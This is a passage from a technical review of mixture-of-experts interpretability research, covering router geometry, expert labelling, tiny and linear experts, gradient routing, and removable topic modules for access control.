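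*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* makes a closer comparison between two models with a billion parameters and identical starting weights. One had a balancing penalty and a term that keeps the scores small. The other had no penalty and instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score, raising it for underused experts. With the penalty, the experts' rows in the router matrix had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.57 to 0.63 in the three layers measured, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 without it. This is because the penalty adjusts every row on every token, while the task loss adjusts only the rows of the selected experts.

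The paper concludes that the penalty erodes specialisation, but similar router rows can still lead to different choices. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96, but it doesn't change the difference between their scores for any hidden state. Subtracting the average row from each row before comparing them would show whether the penalty had made the experts harder to tell apart.

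### Do experts divide up the hidden states?

If the experts had separate subjects, we might expect the hidden states they receive to vary in different directions. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested this in three layers of each of six models. They found the 128 main directions of variation in each expert's inputs and measured how much these directions differed between experts. They then divided this difference by the difference within an expert, between the directions for small neighbourhoods of its inputs and those for all its inputs.

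The ratio had a median of 0.97 and never exceeded 1.06. The directions therefore varied no more between experts than within a typical expert. The choice of experts still mattered, because in all 18 layers the selected experts' directions explained more of a token's hidden state than those of a comparable alternative group. The alternatives typically left 28 per cent more unexplained.

Experts whose inputs vary in overlapping directions could still handle separate subjects, because the measure subtracts the average of each expert's inputs. For example, two clouds of points on a chart could both be stretched vertically, with one far to the left and the other far to the right. They vary in the same direction, but a router could separate them perfectly with a straight line. The result shows only that experts don't each have their own directions of variation.

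Tian and colleagues also looked at whether each expert selected for a token covers something the others miss, as is commonly assumed. In three models, they compared a selected expert with the highest-scoring expert the router left out, keeping the experts ranked above it fixed. The selected expert accounted for more of what remained of the hidden state in all 39 comparisons. But its advantage was always smaller alongside the experts actually selected with it than alongside alternative ones. This makes sense for a standard router, which scores each expert regardless of which others it will choose.

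The lower-ranked experts can still help with prediction. Adding the next expert in the ranking clearly reduced the loss in 24 of the 39 cases, and the rest were inconclusive. But the benefit shrinks quickly. In the last layer of OLMoE, adding the second-ranked expert reduced the loss by 0.091 nats, while adding the eighth reduced it by 0.003.

### Why labels score better than routing explanations

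Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most of their expert labels. When Lasy and colleagues ran their own test of the same labelling method on OLMoE, it scored only 0.31. The difference comes partly from the tests and partly from what the labels describe.

The mix of correct and wrong passages alone has a large effect on a label's F1 score. In the balanced test in *The Expert Strikes Back*, a label that matches 80 per cent of the correct passages and 20 per cent of the wrong ones has an F1 of 0.8. With 15 correct passages and 85 wrong ones, the same label matches 12 correct passages and 17 wrong ones, so its F1 falls to 0.55 even though its accuracy is still 80 per cent.

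Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of passages. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested their labels on the passages where an expert contributed most, whereas the later test included any passage in which the expert ran. For 19 per cent of the OLMoE experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. The later test also used a stricter definition of a match, so we can't say exactly how much each difference matters.

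Describing an expert's strongest contributions is therefore easier than predicting every selection. OLMoE has to run eight experts per layer on every token, even when fewer would be useful. A routing test counts the eighth-ranked expert the same as the first, although the eighth may barely affect the output. The role-playing expert from the previous section could be a real specialist that also processes many ordinary words but has little effect on the output for them. A one-hot router would have no lower-ranked selections, but its modules together would still have to handle every input.

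### Tests that could settle the disagreements

To test whether this reconciliation is right, researchers could randomly sample the tokens that an expert processed and sort them by how much removing the expert raises the loss. They could then test both kinds of description separately on tokens where the expert matters a lot and on tokens where it hardly matters, with the same share of correct examples in each group. If the labels work well where the expert matters and fail only elsewhere, they describe its useful work. If they also fail on many tokens where the expert matters, it has important functions that the labels miss.

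It is also unclear whether an expert performs different operations on unrelated topics. Bruises and diodes have little in common, but the expert might do the same thing for both, such as completing a technical term. Lasy and colleagues leave this question open. Researchers could test this by switching off the neurons in the expert that matter most for bruises and checking whether its performance on diodes drops more than when they switch off randomly chosen neurons that are equally active. Worse performance on both topics would suggest a shared operation, while worse performance only on bruises would suggest that the expert stores two separate skills.

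Testing whether load balancing makes experts mix meanings would require models that differ only in how they balance the load. Counting the clusters of meaning per expert in each model would show whether balancing over more varied text lowers the count from 11 towards six. If the count barely changed, the mixing would more likely come from interference or from having too few experts.

Ye and colleagues would instead describe the path a token takes through the top-ranked expert in each layer. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through nine middle layers often had related meanings, even across languages. The tokens on one path included "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. But nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so any group of tokens sharing a path is likely to be narrow. When the researchers grouped tokens using only the part of the hidden state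 that the router ignores, at least 95 per cent of the groups were still interpretable, though they mostly repeated a single word. A fair comparison would limit descriptions of experts and descriptions of paths to the same total length, then test how much of the routing on new text each set could predict.

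## Does it help to make experts smaller, simpler or more numerous?

Experts may mix unrelated topics because a layer has too few experts, as the pigeonhole argument suggests. If so, one remedy is to add many more. Several research groups have also reduced each expert to a simple calculation. In one of the resulting networks, researchers can remove some of the knowledge of one subject with little damage to other subjects. But many tiny experts still mix concepts, and as experts get smaller, there is more to explain about the router's choices.

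Some evidence suggests that ordinary experts are too large a unit to interpret. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six standard models by how much they contributed to one kind of text, such as medicine or code. The top 6.25 per cent of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent between two samples of the same kind of text, but by only 15 to 24 per cent between different kinds. Of the neurons that ranked this highly for only one kind of text, 66 to 83 per cent were in 13 to 23 per cent of the experts, but those experts also held neurons for other kinds of text.

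### How many features share an expert?

Suppose that a layer has to represent 10 million features. This is about the number in the largest transcoders that Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, trained at Anthropic in 2025. (A transcoder is a wide network that learns to imitate one feed-forward layer using only a few active features at a time.) Suppose too that every feature belongs to exactly one expert and that the experts share the features equally:

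| Experts | Features per expert | Bits supplied by the choice of expert | Bits still needed to identify the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1,250,000 | 3 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 156,250 | 6 | 17.3 |
| 1,024 | 9,766 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 16,384 | 610 | 14 | 9.3 |
| 262,144 | 38 | 18 | 5.3 |

Dividing 10 million features among 262,144 experts still leaves about 38 features per expert. Picking out one of the 10 million takes 23.3 bits, however many experts there are. Doubling the number of experts halves the features per expert and moves one of those bits from the expert's internal workings to the router's choice.

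The number of features per neuron doesn't fall unless the layer also gains neurons, as the earlier example of 100 features in 20 neurons showed. A router could still make the neurons easier to interpret by switching each one on only for a narrow range of inputs, which may be why *The Expert Strikes Back* found cleaner neurons in models with sparser routing.

### A quarter of a million experts from 1,024 halves

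Storing 262,144 separate experts in every layer would take a lot of memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, avoid this by building experts from interchangeable halves. A Monet layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and any bottom can pair with any top, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The expert made from bottom i and top j computes

E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

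where U_i and b_i belong to the bottom, V_j and c_j belong to the top, and σ is the nonlinear step. The router scores the bottoms and the tops separately and keeps the best few of each. The weight of an expert is the weight of its bottom multiplied by the weight of its top. Each layer makes several such selections in parallel and adds up the results. In a second version of Monet, the halves are the left and right sides of each expert.

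Monet's training resembles the recipe with two entropy terms. One penalty encourages even use of the halves. The other is 1 minus the largest routing weight, so it is zero for a one-hot choice. The choices still did not become fully one-hot. An expert that responds to "Bayesian" had a weight of 64 per cent on the token that activated it most strongly.

The halves also limit which experts can run together. Suppose one selection gives equal weight to bottoms 1 and 2 and to tops 1 and 2. All four pairings then run with a weight of 0.25, and the selection can't run only 1–1 and 2–2. Leaving out the constants c_j, and writing g_i and h_j for the weights of the bottoms and tops, the output of one selection is

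(Σ_j h_j V_j) (Σ_i g_i σ(U_i x + b_i))

The first bracket averages the tops' parameters, so unless the choice is one-hot, each selection runs a single blended top rather than one of the 512 stored in the layer.

Park and colleagues label individual experts by the tokens with the highest routing weights. They contrast the "Bayesian" expert with the "Bay Areas" expert to argue that experts respond to meaning and not just to the letters "Bay". But in seven of the ten examples for "Bay Areas", the token is "Water", in names such as "South Florida Water Management District", so "American water authorities" would be a better label.

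### Removing a subject

The stronger evidence for Monet comes from deleting experts. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 subjects if the router favoured it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. They deleted each subject's experts in turn and retested the model on MMLU. For comparison, they did the same with neurons in an ordinary model of similar size, built on the LLaMA design. The average results were:

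| Model | Share assigned to each subject | Loss on the deleted subject (points) | Loss on other subjects (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monet | 2.2% of experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary model | 6% of neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Monet's drops in performance were much more selective than the ordinary model's. The deletions for other subjects act as a control, since they show that performance on a subject usually holds up when other subjects' experts are removed. But the comparison puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage, because the researchers deleted a larger share of it.

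The deletions also left much of each subject in place. A Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters answers about 35 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so a loss of 2.7 points is between a quarter and a third of its advantage over guessing. The loss was 5.5 points for chemistry and 0.8 for law.

The effects were larger in a version trained on computer code. Deleting the experts for Python lowered the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points in Python and by an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. The effect was weakest for JavaScript, with losses of 9.1 points in JavaScript and an average of 1.4 points in the other languages. Park and colleagues also deleted experts whose routing weights rose with the toxicity of the text. Deleting 4.1 per cent of experts cut the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic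 prompt from 93 to 77 per cent without lowering the average score on eight general tests.

These results show that the model depends on certain groups of experts for certain subjects, which is more than most studies of routing have shown. But 2.2 per cent of 262,144 is about 5,800 experts per layer, so someone could successfully delete the chemistry group without knowing what any one of its experts does.

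Monet is slightly less capable than an ordinary model. On the eight general tests, the version with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 46.3 per cent with bottom and top halves and 47.8 per cent with left and right halves. A LLaMA-style model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 48.4 per cent.

### Wide layers with few active neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, aim for readable neurons instead of readable experts. They start from the fact that a mixture of experts is equivalent to one wide layer. If expert j has neuron activations z_j, output matrix W_j and routing weight ω_j, the layer's output is

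Σ_j ω_j W_j z_j = W z

where W places the experts' matrices side by side and z stacks the lists ω_j z_j. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons, two of them active, this is a layer of 16,384 neurons in which at least 12,288 are off. Both the width and the sparse activation should reduce superposition.

Their model, MoE-X, makes activations sparser still. Its experts use ReLU, and its router favours the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. It estimates the active fraction of expert j as

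Φ(μ_j(x) / s_j(x))

Here μ_j(x) and s_j(x) are the mean and spread of the inputs to the expert's neurons, estimated from its weights, and Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed number falls below a given value. If the ratio is −1 for one expert and 0 for another, an estimated 16 per cent of the first expert's neurons will be active (about 325) and half of the second's (1,024), so the router ranks the first higher. The router has no weights of its own, so training it to favour an expert also pushes that expert towards sparser activations. Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifier also chose modules by their own activations, but it chose the strongest rather than the sparsest.

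Yang and colleagues tested the neurons with models trained on written records of chess games, because the position on the board shows what a neuron ought to represent. Coverage is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each property of the board, averaged over all the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
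| Ordinary (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard, with the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Standard, with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for nearly all of MoE-X's gain in reconstruction over a standard mixture of experts, and the router adds only 0.01. Coverage hardly changes. The advantage over the ordinary model may also come from width rather than routing. Coverage is measured using the best neuron for each property, and the standard mixture and MoE-X have four times as many neurons as the ordinary model. In a preliminary study, an ordinary network with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, though its training may have differed.

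Monet scored below the ordinary model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts can't work independently because they are built from shared halves. When the research group EleutherAI gave transcoders a similar selection method, based on pairs of shared keys, the training trends suggested that they would never match ordinary transcoders. Monet's poor chess scores don't contradict the deletion results, because a network can keep chemistry and law in separate large groups of experts even if no single neuron matches a concept.

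Yang and colleagues also compared MoE-X on ordinary text with a sparse autoencoder trained on the small GPT-2 model. A language model described each of 1,000 random neurons or features, then used the description to judge which new passages activated that neuron or feature. The passages covered weak activations as well as strong ones, which makes this a fairer test than one based on the strongest examples. The small MoE-X only matched the autoencoder, so the claim that MoE-X surpasses autoencoders on text depends on the medium-sized MoE-X.

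MoE-X has a clearer advantage in accuracy, because its neurons are part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's hidden states. Running GPT-2 on the autoencoder's approximation raised its perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6. The small MoE-X scored 19.4, slightly worse than a standard mixture of experts at 18.4, but the medium one scored 14.8, slightly better than the standard model's 15.4.

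### Experts that apply a linear map

An expert is also easier to analyse if it has no nonlinear step. Lindsey and colleagues replace a feed-forward layer in a finished model with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, which they train to imitate the layer:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Each transform t has a gate, φ(e_t · x − b_t), and a matrix, U_t V_t. The gate determines whether and how strongly the transform applies its matrix to the hidden state. There is no softmax, so increasing one gate doesn't directly reduce the others. A penalty on active transforms keeps most of them off.

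The method addresses a weakness of transcoders, which can break a calculation into a huge number of special cases. Lindsey and colleagues found transcoder features for single sums, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Covering every sum this way would take 100 features, one for each ordered pair of digits. But if the hidden state arranges the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, adding 9 is a rotation of 324 degrees, which takes 6 (at 216 degrees) to 5 (at 180 degrees). Ten rotations would cover all 100 sums. Barez and colleagues describe this as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations.

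With the same number of active parts, the smallest MOLTs imitated the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In another model, MOLTs also matched the original layer's response to small input changes better than transcoders did. But there is much more to interpret in an active transform than in an active transcoder feature. A feature writes along one direction, while a transform can write along as many independent directions as its rank, which ranges from 32 to 512. The average rank is about 83 in the mix of sizes that worked best.

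Lindsey and colleagues could often tell when a transform was active. One responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. It was harder to interpret what the transforms did. A "France" transform carried a signal from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds little to what the two features already show. The researchers recommend using MOLTs together with sparse autoencoders, since a transform connects features but doesn't identify them.

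Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, propose a close relative with up to 86,015 linear experts per layer. To save memory, every expert uses the same matrix D and has its own list of scaling factors c_n, one for each number in the output. If a_n is the routing weight of expert n and z is the list of hidden activations, the output is

(Σ_n a_n c_n) ∗ (Dᵀz)

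where ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This design also imitated layers more accurately than transcoders with equally few active parts, and it was about as good on 34 tests of detecting and steering concepts. However, an expert only turns the outputs of a shared calculation up or down, so interpreting it requires understanding D first.

### One direction in, one direction out

The smallest possible expert reads one direction in the hidden state and writes along one direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak use 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers. An expert computes

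w_up · SiLU(w_down · h)

where w_down · h measures how far the hidden state h points along the expert's reading direction, SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and w_up is the direction in which the expert writes. The router stores a position for each expert and picks those closest in angle to the token's own position.

Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction". Yet when they looked at the ten words that each expert promoted most, they sorted the experts as follows:

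| Type of expert | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Specialist in one clear category | 15% |
| Converts one concept into another, such as a verb stem into an ending | 8% |
| Absorbs common words and stray symbols | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

Both statements can be true because they use different meanings of "monosemantic". Each expert has one reading direction and one writing direction by design, but neither has to correspond to one concept. Suppose a model promotes "before" when the hidden state moves along (1, 0) and "Paris" when it moves along (0, 1). An expert that writes (1, 1) has a single writing direction but promotes both words. The actual model's hidden state has 1,024 numbers, far fewer than the words in its vocabulary, so many words have to share directions.

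The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary neuron in a feed-forward layer reads one direction and writes one direction too, and such neurons can still be polysemantic.

The clear specialists affect the model's output in ways that match their labels. Moving a token's position towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median rise of 321 per cent. Replacing the writing direction of an expert for place names cut the probability of place names by 46 per cent on prompts about places and had no effect on control prompts. An ordinary linear router allowed comparable steering with slightly better perplexity (32.8 against 33.9). The special router mainly makes it easier to find the right expert.

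Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removes the nonlinear step as well. The layer selects a few neurons from a large pool and computes

Σ_i g_i w_out,i (w_in,i · z)

where g_i is the router's score for neuron i and is zero for all but eight neurons. The layer adds up several such groups. Once the router has set the scores, everything else in the layer is a single matrix multiplication. In models trained with equal computation, this layer matched or beat several standard designs, including ordinary mixtures of experts. Adding a nonlinear step to the neurons made the perplexity worse, raising it from 18.2 to at least 20.6.

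### Shared and private outputs

Small experts may still be hard to interpret if they all change the same numbers in the layer's output. In a standard mixture of experts, every expert can change every number. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each of 768 experts its own number in the output. Each expert has eight neurons and takes the whole hidden state as input, and 38 experts run for each token.

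The first test of the idea used an artificial task in which 32 hidden causes generated the data. A standard mixture of experts and the new design predicted equally well, and each one's router carried about 3 nats of information about the cause, out of a possible 3.47. But parts of the standard model's output mixed more causes than parts of the new model's output did. Informative routing therefore doesn't guarantee that the layer's output keeps the causes separate.

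The researchers then trained language models and had another model describe what each output number responded to. They scored each description as (r − q)/(1 − q), where r is how well it fitted its own number on new passages and q is how well a description borrowed from a different number fitted that same number on those passages. As a control, they repeated the test after a random rotation, which replaces the original numbers with arbitrary mixtures of them.

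| Model | Specificity | After random rotation | Loss on new text (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.268 | 0.289 | 2.220 |
| Separate outputs | 0.523 | 0.384 | 2.417 |

Individual outputs of the standard mixture were no easier to describe than random combinations of them. The test didn't examine neurons inside the experts, so some of those could still be interpretable. Separate outputs were easier to describe, but perplexity was about 22 per cent higher than for the standard mixture, which had a third more parameters. Each separate output is also zero for about 95 per cent of tokens, so sparseness might explain part of the improvement. An ordinary network that kept only its 38 largest outputs would be a useful control.

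### The choices become the thing to explain

Mehta's argument for one-hot choices relied on a single expert contributing, but networks of tiny experts have to combine several because one can't do enough alone. A layer that picks 38 experts out of 768 has more than 10^64 possible combinations. The router can also spread its weight over many experts before keeping only the top few. In the last layer of Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, the router's entropy before that cut was 4.92 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 137 experts.

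A case study by Mankash and colleagues shows that a few readable experts may explain little of a model's prediction. For the prompt "A right angle is 90", their model predicted "degrees" with a probability of 0.715, using 722 active experts across 19 layers. They found a chain of four experts with fitting labels, such as "measurement numbers". Switching off all four lowered the score for "degrees" far more than switching off other sets of four did, but its probability fell only to 0.670.

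Schug responds by interpreting the router's whole pattern of choices. In a small model trained on children's stories, Schug recorded which neurons the router selected for each token and how strongly, then searched other stories for the most similar patterns. The pattern for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the pattern for the name "Max" resembled those for other names. For "wore", even the closest patterns were quite different and belonged to tokens with no clear connection in meaning.

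Schug also tested whether the patterns affect the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The turtle was", where the stories suggest "slow", Schug replaced the noun's pattern with the pattern for the noun in a paired prompt. This moved the prediction towards the second noun's adjective, but only moderately. The effect was larger at the noun than at the last word of the prompt, so the layers seem to retrieve the fact when they process the noun.

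These comparisons show which tokens the router treats alike, but not why. *RouterInterp* tried to explain this for ordinary experts, but here there are many more choices to describe.

Experts this small should also be compared with the neurons of an ordinary network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many of the active transcoder features in late layers closely match single neurons of the original model, so ordinary neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers have assumed. Evidence that a router helps would have to show that one-neuron experts are easier to interpret than the neurons of an ordinary network with the same width and equally few active neurons.

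## What changes when people decide what each module is for?

People can give each module a purpose before training instead of letting a router learn how to divide the work. They can restrict a module to one part of the input, label the training data so that each topic updates its own module, or reward a module for performing a named role. Restricted inputs and labelled data tie modules to known topics, while naming roles has done little by itself. None of these methods makes a module's weights easier to read, and they cover only topics that someone thought to name.

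### Modules that see only part of the input

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, propose InterpretCC, a network in which each expert receives one group of input features. One task is to predict early in an online course whether a student will pass, using 45 weekly measurements such as video clicks and forum activity. Before training, someone sorts the measurements into groups, such as effort and regularity. With K groups, the output is

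Σ_i G_i(x) f_i(x_i)

where x_i contains only the features in group i, f_i is that group's expert, and G_i(x) is its weight. A gating network computes the weights from all the features. During training every expert stays at least partly on, but afterwards a threshold switches off those with low weights. Several experts can remain on, so the choice is sparse but not one-hot. The network makes this choice once per student rather than once per layer, which makes it easier to follow than the routing in a language model.

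The researchers compared three ways of grouping the measurements: by the study that introduced each one, by learning patterns from educational research, and by asking GPT-4. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the students who pass and the students who fail. The averages are recalculated from the four courses because three of the published averages are half a point too high.

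| Course | Ordinary network | Grouped by study | Grouped by pattern | Grouped by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSP | 82.8 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| Geo | 73.0 | 69.6 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| HWTS | 73.9 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 75.1 |
| VA | 74.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 71.0 |
| Average | 76.2 | 75.1 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

No grouping is best for every course. Swamy and colleagues' main comparison uses the best of three groupings for each course, which makes the method look better than it would with one grouping throughout. Still, the groups don't seem to reduce accuracy much. InterpretCC scored 94.9 per cent on a breast cancer dataset, against 89.7 for an ordinary network, and was within a point of the ordinary network on news articles and film reviews.

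An expert that is switched off contributes nothing to the output, so a list of the active experts is exact. But the gating network reads every feature, including those of experts that are off. Swamy and colleagues are therefore not quite right to suggest that the model can justify statements such as "the model did not use any other aspects". Suppose the regularity expert gives a student a 0.9 chance of passing and the video expert gives 0.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.78. A change in the student's forum activity could reverse the weights and lower the prediction to 0.42, even though the forum expert stays off. The researchers acknowledge that the gating network is a black box, but they argue that a teacher can act on knowing which aspects mattered, but not on knowing why the network selected them.

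The names of the groups can also mislead. For text, InterpretCC sends each word to one of ten experts based on the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to sort books by subject. The "language" expert had high weights on film reviews, and the researchers suspect it was collecting words that had little to do with any Dewey subject.

### What the teachers judged

Swamy and colleagues also asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of the predictions for four students in one course. The explanations came from two versions of InterpretCC and two earlier designs. NAM runs a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results, while SENN explains a prediction through concepts that it learns during training. One version of InterpretCC had an expert for each group of features. The other switched individual features on or off before passing them to a single network, so it had no experts.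 The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

| Criterion | NAM | SENN | InterpretCC, groups | InterpretCC, single features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps in giving the student feedback | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Complete | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
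| Concise | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Overall | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

The teachers clearly preferred the version without experts. The version with experts scored almost the same overall as SENN, and teachers found its explanations the least complete. The study therefore supports short explanations but provides little evidence for routed modules.

The study also measured only what teachers thought of the explanations. The researchers didn't test whether teachers could predict the model's output for another student, spot a wrong prediction or give better feedback. They turned each model's explanation into a short text and a graph, editing more for NAM and SENN, and they note that the presentation may have affected the ratings.

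### Choosing which parameters learn

InterpretCC needs inputs that people can sort in advance. This is harder for a topic such as virology, which a language model learns from many ordinary words in combination. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, attach the labels to training examples instead and use them to control which parameters each example can update. The network computes its output as usual, but a mask blocks part of the gradient on the way back. For a layer with activations a, the layer passes on

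m ∗ a + (1 − m) ∗ stop(a)

where m is the mask, ∗ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and stop(a) is a frozen copy of the activations that has no gradient. If a is (3, 5) and m is (1, 0), the layer still passes on (3, 5), but the gradient flows back only through the first neuron. The example therefore can't change the weights that produced the 5. An ordinary router selects the parameters that run, whereas gradient routing selects the parameters that learn.

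The researchers first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds them. They let digits 0 to 4 update only the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16, and added a penalty on large values. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Without gradient routing, a network trained on only one set of digits could also rebuild the other set well, so this separation isn't automatic.

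### How unlabelled examples end up in the same place

In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues labelled just one token, "California". In 13 of the 20 layers, they let that token's gradient pass through only one of the numbers in the residual stream. After training, adding to that number made the model write about California. But "California" would be too narrow a name for it, because the tokens most closely associated with it included "Oregon", "Texas", "Florida" and "Sacramento", none of which they had labelled.

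Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps:

1. The labelled examples create features in the designated part that are useful for a wider topic.
2. The designated part also runs on related examples without labels, where these features improve the predictions.
3. Because the errors on those examples are now smaller, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

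The last step follows from the size of the gradient. In a language model, the gradient that raises the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the designated part raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for the whole network.

Absorption therefore requires the designated part to run on unlabelled examples, so it doesn't occur in DEMix, an earlier design that gives each kind of text its own expert and runs only that one. In an experiment with children's stories, the researchers tried to isolate those that mention forests or trees but labelled only some of them. DEMix sent the unlabelled ones to its general expert, which also learned about forests. With gradient routing, removing the designated neurons harmed predictions on forest stories more than retraining without the labelled stories did. But routing more stories made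 the model worse at predicting other stories.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for absorption directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a small part designated for Spanish. When they measured gradients without masks, Spanish examples mostly updated the Spanish part, and English examples mostly updated the rest. However, the rest received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone can't explain why it learned so little Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. With the Spanish part removed, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many.

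People can also use labels to train a router. Cloud and colleagues built an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares and can reach either a diamond or a ghost. Its router blends the outputs of two experts. The researchers wanted the agent to reach diamonds, but most training cases had no label showing which one it had reached. In the labelled cases, they updated only the matching expert and trained the router to choose it. After training, using only the diamond expert steered the agent towards diamonds even in the unlabelled cases. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts only in cases that would be labelled.

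### Modules that can be removed

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, apply these ideas to larger language models. Their aim is to let a company offer knowledge with dangerous uses, such as virology, only to customers it trusts. Each layer of their design, GRAM, has a large core that always runs and a small module for each sensitive topic:

output = core(h) + Σ_i m_i E_i(h)

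Here h is the hidden state, E_i is the module for topic i, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. Virology text always runs through and updates the virology module, but only sometimes updates the core. General text updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core works with or without it.

The main model had about 800 million parameters in its core. The researchers trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. They compared it with five models trained separately on filtered data, one on general text only and four on general text plus one topic. With its modules switched on or off to match, the main model performed about as well as each of the five. When they switched on all four modules, performance on virology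 stayed the same, although the model had never trained in that state. Retraining on 512 passages about a removed topic restored only about as much performance on it as in the filtered models.

This is stronger evidence that a module is causally necessary than most of the routing experiments described so far provide, because removing the module has nearly the same effect as never training on its topic. But the module holds only what its topic adds to the model's general knowledge. Roland and colleagues measure performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, the score on removed topics was still 0.77. Models trained without those topics scored 0.78, because much of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories.

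The core also benefits from seeing the sensitive topics, so isolation has a cost. The scores on the children's stories were:

| How often labelled stories update the core | General stories | Topics with their module on | Removed topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Absorption seems to have helped when labels were missing. The researchers hid half the labels from a model with 400 million parameters and ran all the modules on the unlabelled text. The score on removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on imperfectly filtered data. They have not directly tested whether absorption explains the result in these models, or tried label errors that follow a pattern. For example, if virology papers in one language never had labels, the module might absorb less from them.

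Isolation worked at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one training run each. With only the virology module on, the score on the other three topics, relative to an ordinary model of the same size, fell as models grew. In absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed topics, as Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post. Nobody has tested whether the modules stay separate after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models. Some topics may overlap too much with useful knowledge to separate cleanly.

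GRAM doesn't constrain how a module represents what it learns. In the main model, the virology module has 640 neurons in each of 24 layers, or 15,360 in total. We know what kind of text they were trained on and what the model loses without them, but not what any individual neuron does.

### Does naming a role make explanations faithful?

People can also use the training objective to give a module a role, without restricting its inputs or updates. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) tests an existing design of this kind on tasks that combine different types of input, such as screenshots of apps and diagrams of their layout. The design has one expert for information only in the screenshot, another for information only in the diagram, a "redundancy" expert for what both contain, and a "synergy" expert for what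 only the combination reveals. Training encourages these roles by replacing one input with random noise. For example, the screenshot expert's output should change when noise replaces the screenshot, but not when it replaces the diagram.

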